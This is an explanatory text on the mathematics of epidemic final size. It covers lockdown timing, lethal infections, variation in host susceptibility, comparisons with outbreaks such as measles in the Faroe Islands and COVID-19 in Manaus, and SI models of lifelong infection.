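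Restrictions that are too mild cannot keep total infections down to the limit, however long they last. In the French example, restrictions have to cut transmission to 56% of normal or less. At 56%, R0 falls from 2.9 to about 1.6, and an epidemic with that R0 infects 65.5% of people, which is the herd immunity threshold for the original R0. With milder restrictions, the epidemic would overshoot the threshold while they were still in force.

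People's caution can have a similar effect. *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (2024) models people who take precautions in response to the risk of infection. If enough of them respond strongly enough, overshoot disappears and the final size equals the threshold. An even stronger response does not reduce the final size further.

### Starting too early

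Starting restrictions earlier can lead to more infections, as can making them stricter. Britton and Leskelä simulated lockdowns in *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (2022). The infection had an R0 of 3 and an average infectious period of five days, and the simulation started with 1,000 infected people in a population of 10 million. Each lockdown prevented 75% of transmission.

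| Lockdown | Final size |
|---|---|
| None | 94.0% |
| Day 23.6 to day 43.6 | 75.8% |
| Day 16.6 to day 43.6 | 90.7% |
| 27 days, starting on day 23.4 | 72.3% |
| Lower limit for temporary restrictions | 66.7% |

Adding a week at the beginning of the 20-day lockdown raised the final size from 75.8% to 90.7%, because a large second wave followed. Adding time at the end of a lockdown never increases the final size in the model.

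Di Lauro and colleagues explain why timing matters by treating a short, strict lockdown as a reset that sharply reduces the number of infected people but leaves the number of susceptible people almost unchanged. If the lockdown comes very early, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so the epidemic restarts and takes much the same course, only later. They think this happened when schools closed after their first case of pandemic influenza in 2009. If the lockdown comes near the peak, too few people are still susceptible for cases to rise much again. *Optimal reduction of an epidemic outbreak size via temporary quarantine* (2024) similarly found that, on networks, the best time to start a short quarantine is just before the threshold.

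This advice applies only if the aim is to minimise the total number of infections. In Britton and Leskelä's example, the best-timed 20-day lockdown only reduced the peak from 30.0% of people infected at once to 28.9%. A different set of restrictions, starting on day 17 and with the same total amount of restriction, cut the peak to 7.5% but raised the final size to 84.3%. An early lockdown can also give time to prepare hospitals or develop treatments, even if it prevents few infections by itself.

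Aiming for the threshold would also be very difficult. Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Transmission dynamics reveal the impracticality of COVID-19 herd immunity strategies*, found that social distancing would first have to bring transmission within a narrow range. People would then have to adjust it precisely as the number of susceptible people fell, and keep it up for a long time to avoid overwhelming hospitals. Brett and Rohani did not think this was feasible.

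The final size can fall below the threshold if a vaccine makes people immune before restrictions end, if restrictions never end, or if they eliminate the infection. In the SIR equations, the infected fraction never reaches zero, so a few infected hosts always remain to start a second wave. In a real population, the last infected host may recover or die without infecting anyone, and another epidemic can then begin only if the infection arrives from outside.

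## When infection kills the host

The SIR model counts both dead and immune hosts as removed, so Kermack and McKendrick defined the removal rate as the recovery rate plus the death rate. They could use weekly plague deaths in Bombay as a rough count of removals because at least 80 to 90% of reported cases were fatal.

Brauer and Castillo-Chavez (2012) note in *Epidemic Models* that death, immunity and isolation are medically very different but often equivalent in a model. The equivalence can fail if dead hosts are still infectious. *Assessing the Efficiency of Cordon Sanitaire as a Control Strategy of Ebola* (2015) models such an outbreak, and the ordinary final-size relation still holds there as long as R0 includes infections from the dead. The equivalence can also fail if deaths change how often the surviving hosts meet each other, which can change the final size.

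### Two kinds of survivor

Final size measures infections, not deaths. Some survivors never caught the infection, and others caught it and recovered. If f is the fraction of infected hosts that die, the surviving fraction of the population is

s + (1 − f)(1 − s) = 1 − f + fs

The first term on the left is the escape fraction, and the second is the fraction that recovered.

Killing every host therefore requires both a final size of 1 and certain death. In a population of a million, an infection that reaches everyone and kills 99% of them leaves 10,000 survivors, all of them recovered. An infection that always kills but has an R0 of 5 leaves about 7,000 survivors under the ordinary final-size relation, none of whom ever caught it. With an R0 of 5 and a 99% death rate, about 17,000 people survive, of whom about 10,000 recovered and 7,000 were never infected.

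### How deaths change contacts

Suppose an epidemic in a population of 1,000 has reached a point where 200 hosts are susceptible, 300 are infected and 500 are removed. At the start, each host met ten others a day.

If the 500 removed hosts are immune, an infected host still meets ten others a day, two of them susceptible. If the 500 are dead, the number of susceptible hosts it meets depends on how the living behave. Under density-dependent transmission, the living meet only half as many others as before, because half the population has gone. An infected host then has five contacts a day, 40% of them with susceptible hosts, so it again meets two.

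In this case, deaths don't change the fraction of hosts that escape infection. An infected host has fewer contacts, but just as many with susceptible hosts, because the only contacts lost are with hosts that would have been immune. The SIR equations are therefore unchanged, and the ordinary final-size relation holds whatever the death rate. With an R0 of 2, about 20% of hosts escape infection even if it kills every infected host.

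Living hosts may instead keep meeting ten others a day, which is called frequency-dependent transmission. An infected host then meets four susceptible hosts a day rather than two. Dead hosts take up none of the infected host's contacts, so they don't shield the remaining susceptible hosts as immune hosts would have.

### The final size with constant contacts

Let N be the living population as a fraction of the original population. With constant contacts, a fraction S/N of an infected host's contacts are with susceptible hosts, so

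dS/dt = −βSI/N

The population shrinks only through deaths, which are a fraction f of removals:

dN/dt = −fγI

Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates both I and time, as in the derivation of the ordinary relation:

dS/dN = (R0/f) × S/N

Both S and N are almost 1 at the start. Integrating from there gives S = N^(R0/f). At the end, S is the escape fraction s, and N is the surviving fraction, 1 − f + fs. The final-size relation for constant contacts is therefore

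s = (1 − f + fs)^(R0/f)

As f approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches exp(−R0(1 − s)), which gives the ordinary final-size relation. When f is 0.5 and R0 is 2, the equation becomes s = (0.5 + 0.5s)^4, and iteration converges to about 0.087. The table compares the two assumptions about contacts when R0 is 2.

| Fraction of infected hosts that die (f) | Escape, if contacts fall with the population | Die, if contacts fall with the population | Escape, if contacts stay constant | Die, if contacts stay constant |
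|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 9% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 0.7% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

Diekmann, de Koeijer and Metz (1996), in *On the Final Size of Epidemics within Herds*, obtained the same result in the form of two equations, where f is the fraction of infected hosts that survive. They distinguish the direct effect of death, that some infected hosts die, from its indirect effect, that more hosts catch the infection. The indirect effect is small when R0 is large, because few hosts would have escaped infection even if no hosts died, but it can be very large when R0 is just above 1. With an R0 of 1.1, the ordinary relation gives a final size of 18%, but the final size is 100% if contacts stay constant and the infection always kills.

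*An age-of-infection model with both symptomatic and asymptomatic infections* (Bai, 2021) provides a second check by giving limits on the final size when some infected hosts die. The escape fraction must lie between the ordinary values for R0 and for R0/(1 − f). For an R0 of 2 and an f of 0.5, those limits are 20% and 2%, and the 9% in the table falls between them.

Whether a deadlier germ kills more hosts or fewer can depend on how contacts change as the population shrinks. Suppose an infected host infects 0.4 others per day at first, recovers at a rate of 0.1 per day and dies at the same rate. R0 is then 2, and half of infected hosts die. Doubling the death rate shortens the infectious period, so R0 falls to 1.33, while the fraction of infected hosts that die rises to two thirds. If contacts fall with the population, total deaths drop from 40% of the population to 30%. If contacts stay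 constant, total deaths rise from 46% to 50%.

### Why no host escapes in the last case

When f is 1, the relation becomes s = s^R0. The only solutions are s = 1, which means no epidemic, and s = 0. Any epidemic that takes off therefore kills every host in the model, even if R0 is only slightly above 1.

In an ordinary epidemic, the danger to a susceptible host declines as infected hosts become fewer, because a growing share of its contacts are with immune hosts. Here every living host is either susceptible or infected. The equations imply that the ratio of susceptible to infected hosts falls at a constant exponential rate, β − γ. If β is 0.4 per day and γ is 0.2, the ratio halves about every three and a half days. If there are 999 susceptible hosts for each infected one at the start, the two groups are equal in size after about five weeks, when half the population is dead. About five weeks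 after that, there are 999 infected hosts for each susceptible one.

The number of infected hosts is falling by then, but the number of susceptible hosts is falling faster. A susceptible host meets almost only infected hosts, so its daily risk of infection stays close to β until it becomes infected.

Ball and O'Neill (1993), in *A modification of the general stochastic epidemic motivated by AIDS modelling*, studied an equation of the same form, in which the rate of new infections is βxy/(x + y) for x susceptible and y infectious hosts. The denominator excludes removed hosts because they no longer mix with the others. They could have died, or they could be immune and have withdrawn from all contact.

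The number of hosts that escape infection also depends on when infected hosts die. In their 1996 paper, Diekmann and colleagues assume that a host's risk of dying at any moment is proportional to its infectiousness. They think this is reasonable if the germ causes illness by multiplying in the organs that shed it, but harder to defend if illness and shedding involve different organs. They found no simple formula without this assumption. If infected hosts stopped transmitting after a few days but died months later, they would still take up contacts while the epidemic lasted. With an R0 of 2, about 20% of hosts would then escape, as in the ordinary model, even though every infected host later died.

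### The last few hosts

The result for f = 1 also depends on each infected host making contacts at the same rate until the population is gone. In a population of 1,000 with an R0 of 2, by the equations, there are about 31 infected hosts when one susceptible host remains. If they keep making contacts at the same rate, the chance that they all die without infecting the last host is about 0.2%. But this requires an infected host with one living companion to meet it as often as it once met all 999 others combined. Kermack and McKendrick warned that their equations do not strictly hold once a population becomes very small.

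Brauer and Castillo-Chavez reject the assumption that contacts per host stay constant for this reason. They think it more natural for contacts to fall in proportion to the population when few hosts remain, and they prove that some hosts then always escape. One of the formulas they list keeps contacts nearly constant in a large population and makes them proportional to its size in a small one. Suppose that an infection with an R0 of 2 always kills, and that contacts per host fall by half only when 99% of the population is dead. The escape fraction is then about 0.00009, or 91 hosts in a million, compared with 203,000 in a million under the ordinary relation.

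Even if contacts never fall, some hosts escape whenever f is less than 1. Recovered hosts keep the living population from shrinking below 1 − f of its original size, and they absorb some of the contacts. The escape fraction is therefore always larger than (1 − f)^(R0/f). With an R0 of 2 and a 99% death rate, about 93 hosts in a million never catch the infection, and another 10,000 recover. An infection can reach every host only if it always kills, the dead are promptly removed from contact, and contacts do not decline even among the last few hosts.

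### Which hosts keep their contacts

Assuming a constant number of contacts per animal suits species that stay close together whatever their population size. The 1996 paper by Diekmann and colleagues grew out of work on phocid distemper virus in seals, which rest on sandbanks at distances that do not seem to depend on colony size. Outbreak data also suggested that R0 was the same in small and large colonies. Diekmann and colleagues expect the assumption to apply to lion prides, wolf packs, breeding colonies of birds and farm animals. Brauer and Castillo-Chavez add sexually transmitted diseases, since a person's number of partners depends little on population size.

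Density-dependent transmission suits hosts that are spread over a fixed area and meet less often as their numbers fall. Estimates for rabies in European foxes, used in an exercise in Brauer and Castillo-Chavez, imply a threshold of about 0.9 foxes per square kilometre, below which the disease tends to die out. Foxes also live in family groups, where contacts may stay constant as their numbers fall. An infection could then wipe out a family but reduce the regional population only to some way below the threshold.

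Computer worms that probe random internet addresses also fit the density-dependent case. One example is Witty, which destroyed its hosts. A probe sent to a dead machine is wasted, just like a probe sent to a patched one, so the ordinary final-size relation applies even if every infected machine dies.

People fall between the two extremes, but nearer to constant contacts. Brauer and Castillo-Chavez cite data from cities of moderate size in which contacts per person grow as the population raised to the power 0.05. A city ten times larger would have only about 12% more contacts per person. If the same rule held however far deaths reduced the population, an infection with an R0 of 2 that always killed would leave an escape fraction of about 10^−14, which is less than one person in any human population. However, the data come from ordinary cities of different sizes, so they are poor evidence about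 a city that has lost most of its inhabitants.

People also avoid each other when an infection frightens them. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* compares models with and without changes in behaviour across 20 locations. Leaving those changes out raised the estimated final size by a median of 3 percentage points, and by almost 8 in one location. If a disease killed most of the people it infected, fear would probably reduce contacts much more than the shrinking population would.

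## How well real outbreaks match the formula

The final-size relation treats all hosts as equally easy to infect and equally likely to meet one another. Real hosts differ in both respects, and these differences usually leave more of them uninfected than the relation predicts. Earlier immunity, isolation and control measures can also leave more hosts uninfected. Comparing the relation with a real outbreak therefore requires finding out why people escaped infection, as well as how many did.

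### Why the most susceptible hosts catch the infection first

Some hosts catch an infection more easily than others because of their genes, medical history or how often they are exposed. Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2026), in *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations*, model this by giving each host a fixed susceptibility, x, scaled to average 1. Exposure builds up during the epidemic at a rate proportional to the number of infectious hosts. A host with susceptibility x has probability exp(−ax) of still being uninfected after total exposure a.

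Suppose half of the hosts have a susceptibility of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. After a total exposure of 1, 61% of the first half are still uninfected, but only 22% of the second. The average susceptibility of the uninfected hosts has fallen from 1 to 0.77, although no individual host's susceptibility has changed. Infected hosts now infect fewer others because fewer susceptible hosts remain and those hosts are, on average, harder to infect. From case counts alone, this would look much like the weakening germ that William Farr proposed in 1866.

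Izyumtseva and colleagues prove that, per unit of exposure, the average susceptibility of the remaining hosts falls by the current variance in their susceptibility, so it falls faster when those hosts differ more in susceptibility.

### A worked example with an R0 of 2

If a fraction z of hosts catch the infection, the total exposure by the end of the outbreak is R0 × z. A host with susceptibility x therefore escapes with probability exp(−x × R0 × z). When every x is 1, this gives the ordinary final-size relation. Otherwise, the escape fraction is the average of this probability over all hosts.

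Modellers often assume that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities, because the average then has a simple formula. With a mean of 1 and a variance of v, the final-size relation becomes

s = (1 + v × R0 × (1 − s))^(−1/v)

A variance of 1 describes a very unequal population. About 39% of hosts have less than half the average susceptibility, and 10% have more than 2.3 times the average. With an R0 of 2, the relation is

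s = 1/(1 + 2(1 − s))

which can be rearranged as 2s² − 3s + 1 = 0. The solutions are s = 1, which means no epidemic, and s = 0.5. Half of the hosts catch the infection, compared with 80% when all are equally susceptible.

The epidemic also peaks earlier. *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (Montalbán, Corder and Gomes, 2022) shows that the effective reproduction number in this case is R0 × S^(1+v). With an R0 of 2 and a variance of 1, it falls to 1 when S is 0.707, so the herd immunity threshold is about 29% instead of 50%. At that point 70.7% of hosts are still susceptible and their average susceptibility is 70.7% of what it was at the start, so the effective reproduction number is 2 × 0.707 × 0.707, or about 1.

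| Variance of susceptibility | Threshold when R0 is 2 | Final size when R0 is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all hosts equal) | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 62% |
| 1 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 21% | 36% |

The lower threshold applies only to immunity from infection. Random vaccination would still have to reach 50% of hosts.

Unequal susceptibility matters even more when R0 is large. If susceptibility has a variance of 1, the escape fraction is 1/R0, so 10% of hosts escape an infection with an R0 of 10, compared with only 0.005% in the ordinary model. When some hosts are very hard to infect, the share infected therefore approaches 100% much more slowly as R0 rises. Hosts that cannot catch the infection at all escape however high R0 is.

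These comparisons keep R0 the same by fixing the average susceptibility. Izyumtseva and colleagues warn that the result can reverse if something else is fixed instead, such as the average exposure a host can withstand before it catches the infection. A population of equally susceptible hosts may then have the smaller epidemic.

The average and variance of susceptibility do not determine the final size either, as *Epidemiological models with parametric heterogeneity* (2012) points out. Suppose half of the hosts are completely immune and the rest have a susceptibility of 2. The average and variance are both 1, as in the gamma example, but with an R0 of 2 the final size is 40% rather than 50%.

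Such a population behaves like an ordinary one in which half of the hosts were immune from the start. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold*, argue that variation in susceptibility can generally be modelled as immunity in part of the population, but they consider the variation almost impossible to measure. This makes the model very hard to test against data, because a variance chosen after an outbreak can explain almost any shortfall in its size.

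### Contacts and groups out of reach

People also differ in how many others they meet, and those with many contacts tend to catch an infection early. In Montalbán and colleagues' model, if the number of contacts, scaled to a mean of 1, follows a gamma distribution with a variance of 1, the threshold for an R0 of 2 falls to 21%. Their equations then give a final size of 38%.

If contacts are fixed, an infection may be unable to reach some groups. *Epidemics on networks with large initial conditions or changing structure* (Miller, 2018) simulates networks in which half of the hosts have one contact and half have nine, with contacts paired at random. About a tenth of the hosts with one contact are paired with each other, and an infection that starts elsewhere can never reach them. If an infected host has a 50% chance of transmitting to each contact, R0 is 3.6, and Miller's equations imply that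 about 55% of hosts with one contact escape infection, compared with only 0.5% of those with nine. The infection reaches 72% of the population, compared with 97% in a well-mixed population with the same R0. Most of the hosts that escape are linked to the rest of the network, but their only contact never transmits to them.

### Measles, influenza and a fishing crew

Large outbreaks that nobody tried to control are rare, and few have reliable counts of everyone infected. Small, closed communities provide some of the best evidence. The predictions in the table assume that everyone was susceptible at the start and mixed at random.

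| Outbreak | Population | Infected | R0 | Predicted final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, Faroe Islands, 1846 | About 7,800 | About 6,000 (77%) | 12–18 | Over 99.99% |
| Measles, southern Greenland, 1951 | About 4,300 | All but about 5 (99.9%) | 12–18 | Over 99.99% |
| Influenza, English boarding school, 1978 | 763 boys | 512 ill in bed (67%) | 3.8 | 97% |
| COVID-19, fishing vessel, 2020 | 122 | 104 (85%) | 2.5–3.0 | 89–94% |
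| COVID-19, Manaus, 2020 | Over 2 million | Disputed, 48–76% | 2.5–3.0 | 89–94% |

The R0 values for measles and the fishing vessel come from other outbreaks, so these tests are rough. The school's value comes from a standard textbook fit to the daily number of boys in bed.

Measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846 after an absence of 65 years. With an R0 of 12 or more, the final-size relation predicts that less than one person on the islands would escape infection by chance. About 1,800 people escaped. Peter Panum, a Danish doctor who investigated the epidemic, found nearly a hundred old people who had caught measles in 1781 and did not catch it again. Their immunity explains only a small part of these escapes. The islands were separate communities rather than one well-mixed population, and some villages kept measles out by avoiding contact with infected places. Isolation probably explains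 most of the other escapes.

The Greenland measles epidemic came much closer to infecting everyone. The disease had not circulated there before, so almost nobody was already immune. Five of 4,300 people escaped infection, which corresponds to an R0 of about 6.8 in the ordinary relation. If R0 was 12 or more, usually nobody would have escaped by chance alone, so a few people probably had some other protection.

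The Greenland outbreak also tests the effect of unequal susceptibility. If susceptibility to measles had followed a gamma distribution with a variance of 1, an R0 of 15 would have left about 290 people uninfected. Leaving only five would have required an R0 of more than 800. People without immunity must therefore have been much more alike in their susceptibility than the hosts in the worked example, and must have had enough contact with others for the infection to reach nearly all of them.

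The boarding-school outbreak is a common textbook example, but it does not fit the relation especially well. The SIR model can follow the rise and fall in the number of boys in bed, but with an R0 of 3.8 it predicts that only about 19 of the 763 boys would escape infection, and 251 never went to bed with influenza. Some of those 251 probably had infections too mild to be noticed, so the true final size was likely higher than the 67% who went to bed, though nobody can tell how much higher without blood tests. Sending sick boys to bed also separated them from the others, which would have reduced transmission.

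Earlier immunity probably protected the school's adults. Of about 130 adults who had contact with the boys, only one developed similar symptoms. The virus was an H1N1 influenza, a type that had disappeared in 1957, before any of the boys were born, and had returned only in 1977. Many of the adults would have been exposed to related viruses before 1957, although less contact with the boys may also have protected them.

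The outbreak on the fishing vessel, which sailed from Seattle in May 2020, has much better data because researchers tested nearly everyone's blood before departure. Three crew members already had neutralising antibodies, which block the virus from entering cells, and none of the three was infected. Of the 117 others whose blood was tested before departure, 103 were infected. If the three had faced the same risk as the others, the chance of all three escaping infection would have been about 0.2%, so their antibodies very probably protected them.

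Fifteen of the other 119 people on board escaped infection. With an R0 of 2.5, the final-size relation predicts about 13 escapes, so chance could explain nearly all 15. This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because R0 may well have been higher in such close quarters, and the ship returned to port early when a crew member became seriously ill.

Control measures made a much larger difference on the cruise ship Diamond Princess a few months earlier. Japanese authorities confined passengers to their cabins in early February 2020, and 712 of the 3,711 people on board (19%) tested positive. Many of the others avoided infection because the quarantine and later evacuation cut the outbreak short, so the final size is a poor guide to how many people the virus would have infected without intervention.

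### COVID-19 in Manaus

Manaus, the largest city in the Brazilian Amazon, is the most studied test of the formula in a large modern population. The city confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 13 March 2020, and the epidemic peaked in early May. Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020), in *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, used stored blood donations to estimate how many people had caught the virus. For an R0 of 2.5 to 3.0, the formula predicted that 89% to 94% of people would be infected.

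After correcting for test errors and for donors' age and sex, Buss and colleagues found antibodies in 5% of people in April, 45% in May and 53% in June. The share of donors testing positive then fell to 26% by October, because antibodies were declining in people who had recovered. Buss and colleagues corrected for this decline by assuming that few new infections occurred in July and August. They estimated that 66% of the city had caught the virus by July and 76% by October, with an uncertainty range of 67% to 98% for the October figure.

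Even 76% is well below the prediction. With an R0 of 2.5 to 3.0, only 6% to 11% of people in a well-mixed city would have escaped infection by chance. Control measures and caution probably protected many of the others, since restrictions and voluntary distancing both began around mid- to late March. The effective reproduction number fell below 1 in late April, when between 5% and 46% of people had caught the virus. The herd immunity threshold for the same R0 is 60% to 67%, so infections began to decline before immunity alone could have caused a decline in the simple model.

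Nguyen and colleagues, who proved the limit on overshoot, also compared it with data from Manaus. They took an R0 of 2.3 from the epidemic's early growth, which implies an overshoot of about 29%. From Buss and colleagues' estimates, they calculated that 36% of people had caught the virus when the effective reproduction number first reached 1. The observed overshoot was the further 30% who caught it by mid-August, which they treated as the end of the first wave. This was within about one percentage point of the prediction.

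This agreement is weaker than it looks. With an R0 of 2.3, the SIR model predicts that 57% of people would catch the virus by the peak and 86% by the end. The figures from Manaus were 36% and 66%, each about 20 percentage points lower, so only the difference between them closely matched the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues call their analysis crude and acknowledge that it assumes almost no control measures, accurate antibody corrections and a clear end to the first wave.

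Two different explanations would fit those figures better. If precautions had reduced R0 from 2.3 to 1.56 throughout the wave, the SIR model would give 36% infected by the peak and 62% by the end. If there had been no precautions but susceptibility had followed a gamma distribution with a variance of about 0.9, the model would give 36% and 60%. These results are too similar for us to tell which explanation is right from the sizes of the peak and the whole wave, and both could be partly true.

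#### The dispute over the blood surveys

The 76% estimate depends heavily on how quickly antibodies became undetectable. *Correcting for Antibody Waning in Cumulative Incidence Estimation From Sequential Serosurveys* (Kadelka, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the same surveys and found that only 47.6% of people had caught the virus by October, with a range of 43.5% to 53.5%. In this analysis, the total had already reached 47% in May and hardly changed afterwards. If 36% had caught the virus by the peak, the overshoot would be about 12%, less than half of the prediction.

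Buss and colleagues' method implied that 81% of people who had developed detectable antibodies lost them within six months. Kadelka and colleagues instead estimated the rate from repeated tests on recovered patients, and found that 46% would lose them. They also suspected that the June blood donors were unrepresentative. Leaving out June lowered their estimates from May onwards, while leaving out May or July made little difference.

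Blood donors may lose antibodies faster than patients with obvious symptoms, because many donors had mild or unnoticed infections. Prete, Buss and colleagues (2022), in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology*, examined this in 7,675 people in Manaus who gave blood more than once. Antibodies became undetectable after a median of 203 days in these donors, compared with 280 days in recovered patients. Using the donors' rate, Prete and colleagues estimated that 75% of people in Manaus had caught the virus by mid-December 2020, close to the original figure.

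This is a good reason to prefer the higher estimate, but not a conclusive one. When Kadelka and colleagues used a comparison group whose illnesses were closer to those of blood donors, their estimate rose only slightly. A separate study of Manaus residents also found antibodies in 42% to 45% of people about six months into the epidemic. Blood donors are volunteers aged 16 to 69, and they could be less likely than their neighbours to have had the virus because donation rules turn away people with recent symptoms.

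Later work has not resolved the discrepancy. Alexander, Dye and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection over two epidemic waves in Manaus, Brazil*, tracked individual donors' antibodies from April 2020 to March 2021. They estimated an average infection rate of 1.19 per susceptible person per year, at which about 70% of people would catch the virus in a year. The study period includes the second wave, so 70% seems low if 75% had already caught the virus before that wave. However, they did not correct for declining antibodies and probably missed some infections. Most of their sample were men, who caught the virus at a rate 35% higher than women, which would bias the estimate upward.

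*Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* uses a model based on deaths to estimate that 77% of people in Manaus had caught the virus by May 2021. This also suggests a smaller first wave, but deaths are an uncertain measure of infections among the city's residents because its hospitals treated critically ill patients from across the state. Manaus had 69% of the state's deaths but only 46% of its official cases.

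#### The second wave

A large second wave struck Manaus around New Year 2021. If 76% of people were immune and R0 was still 2.5 to 3.0, each case would have infected only 0.6 to 0.7 others in the ordinary model, and no second wave could have started. If only 47.6% were immune, each case could have infected 1.3 to 1.6 others once people resumed normal contact. The lower estimate makes a second wave much easier to explain, even if the virus had not changed.

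However, the Gamma variant appeared in Manaus in November 2020 and accounted for 87% of positive samples by 4 January. It probably spread more easily than earlier variants and partly evaded immunity. Prete and colleagues cite an estimate that 14% to 39% of second-wave infections were reinfections, so the second wave is not clear evidence against the 75% estimate. But even at 39%, most second-wave infections would still have been first infections, so many people who escaped the first wave caught the virus in the second.

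São Paulo had a similar R0 but a much smaller first wave. Buss and colleagues estimated that 29% of its people had caught the virus by October 2020. A separate population survey found 26%, which suggests that blood donors there were reasonably representative. They attribute part of the difference from Manaus to São Paulo's larger population, because an epidemic takes longer to spread through more people. In the SIR model this effect is small, since a city 5.5 times as large needs only about two and a half more doublings in cases to reach the same percentage. Precautions and patterns of contact probably mattered more, and most of those who had escaped infection by October were still susceptible.

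### The claim that COVID-19 would stop early

In 2020, several groups argued that differences between people would stop COVID-19 well before 60% to 70% of the population had caught it. In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) put the threshold at about 40% after including differences in age and social activity.

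Other estimates were much lower. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* cites one model with a threshold of 10% to 25% for an R0 of 3, and another with a threshold of around 10% to 20%. In an extreme example, *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves* calculates a threshold of 8% and a final size of 14% for an R0 of 2.5. The example assumes a gamma distribution with a variance of 10, in which more than half of the population has less than a hundredth of the average susceptibility. *On SIR-type epidemiological models and population heterogeneity effects* (2022) uses less extreme variances, between 1 and 2, and finds that they reduce the threshold from 60–75% to 26–50% for an R0 between 2.5 and 4.

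All these figures follow if people differ that much. The very low thresholds can be tested because they also imply small epidemics. With an R0 of 3 and a threshold of 20%, a gamma distribution of susceptibility gives a final size of about 33% without control measures. If people differ in their number of contacts instead, the final size is about 37%.

Prete and colleagues' survey of eight Brazilian cities contradicts those predictions. By mid-December 2020, before Gamma had spread widely outside Manaus, the estimated share of people who had caught the virus was above 40% in four of the cities, despite restrictions and voluntary caution.

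| City | Infected by 16 December 2020 | Infected by 24 February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Curitiba | 19% | 28% |
| Belo Horizonte | 21% | 28% |
| São Paulo | 27% | 33% |
| Salvador | 35% | 42% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 42% | 55% |
| Recife | 49% | 60% |
| Fortaleza | 49% | 57% |
| Manaus | 75% | 96% |

The February figures include some reinfections, so they overstate how many people were infected, especially in Manaus. The December figures are also uncertain because antibodies decline, but even Kadelka and colleagues' lower estimate for Manaus is far above 37%. Curitiba and Belo Horizonte had the smallest epidemics, and infections there kept rising after reaching about 20%. Restrictions and caution explain their earlier low totals better than a threshold that the epidemic had already reached.

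The more moderate estimate, a threshold of about 40%, is harder to judge. An epidemic can overshoot its threshold, so totals of 49% in Recife and Fortaleza do not contradict the estimate. Later waves do not settle the question either, because new variants raised R0 and evaded some immunity. Those changes would have raised the threshold even if the original estimate had been correct.

Some of the very low estimates came from fitting models to the early course of epidemics. An epidemic slows both when the most susceptible people have already caught the virus and when people stay at home. A model that underestimates the effect of caution will attribute too much of the slowdown to differences in susceptibility. It will then predict that protection will last when it actually disappears once people start meeting again.

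Izyumtseva and colleagues point out that the differences also have to persist, because early infections select the most susceptible hosts only if each host's susceptibility stays the same. Someone who works from home in April may return to a crowded office in October. People who escaped a first wave because they had few contacts can therefore become much easier to infect before the second.

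## Infections that persist or return

The final-size relation applies when infected hosts soon stop transmitting and never catch the infection again. If either condition fails, the infection can reach hosts that would otherwise have escaped. The fraction of hosts still uninfected is exp(−w), where w is Diekmann and colleagues' symbol for each host's total exposure. In the SIR model, w cannot exceed R0. If infected hosts keep transmitting, or become susceptible and catch the infection again, w can grow without limit and the uninfected fraction shrinks towards zero.

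### Hosts that never recover

In the SI model every host is either susceptible or infected, so S is 1 − I, and the infected fraction changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(1 − I)

Collecting the terms in I on one side gives

dI/(I(1 − I)) = β dt

Integrating both sides gives ln(I/(1 − I)) = βt plus a constant. The ratio of infected to susceptible hosts therefore grows exponentially for as long as the epidemic lasts. If I(0) is the fraction infected at the start, solving for I gives

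I(t) = 1/(1 + ((1 − I(0))/I(0)) × exp(−βt))

This is the S-shaped logistic curve. The table shows an infection that starts in one host per thousand and has a β of 0.4 per day.

| Day | Infected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 15 | 29% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 25 | 96% |
| 30 | 99.4% |
| 40 | 99.99% |

Growth is almost exponential at first and fastest on about day 17, when half of the hosts are infected. It then slows because most transmissions reach hosts that are already infected. This does not protect the remaining susceptible hosts. Their daily risk of infection approaches β, here about one in three, as it does in an epidemic that kills every host. The Slammer computer worm of 2003 initially spread along this kind of curve.

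A transmission rate β that varies over time changes when hosts are infected, but not necessarily how many. *Modeling Transmission Intensity in SI Epidemics via CIR and Jacobi Processes* (2026) lets β fluctuate at random and shows that the infected fraction at any moment depends only on the sum of β up to then. If that sum grows without limit, every host is eventually infected, however slow or erratic the spread. Some hosts escape only if control measures reduce β so quickly that the sum stays finite. For example, if one host per thousand is infected at the start and the sum never exceeds 5, the infection reaches at most 13% of hosts.

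### One scale from SIR to SI

The SIR model becomes the SI model when the removal rate, γ, is zero. As γ falls toward zero with β fixed at 0.4 per day, the mean infectious period, 1/γ, lengthens, R0 = β/γ grows without bound, and the escape fraction, which is close to exp(−R0), approaches zero.

| Mean infectious period | R0 | Average number that escape, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2 | 203,000 |
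| 10 days | 4 | 20,000 |
| 25 days | 10 | 45 |
| 50 days | 20 | 0.002 |
| Unlimited | Infinite | 0 |

An epidemic that spares a fifth of its hosts and one that spares none therefore lie on the same scale. How many times an infected host transmits the infection before its removal determines where the infection falls on that scale.

An SIR infection can reach almost everyone, as an SI infection does, even if hosts don't transmit forever. With a β of 0.4, an infectious period of five weeks gives an R0 of 13.8, at which only about one host in a well-mixed million escapes. The SIR infection still dies out afterwards, unlike the SI infection.

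Some human infections are close to the SI end. Epstein-Barr virus, the usual cause of glandular fever, stays in a person's immune cells for life and returns to the saliva from time to time, often without symptoms. Someone who caught it at age three can pass it on at sixty. Around 95% of adults worldwide carry it.

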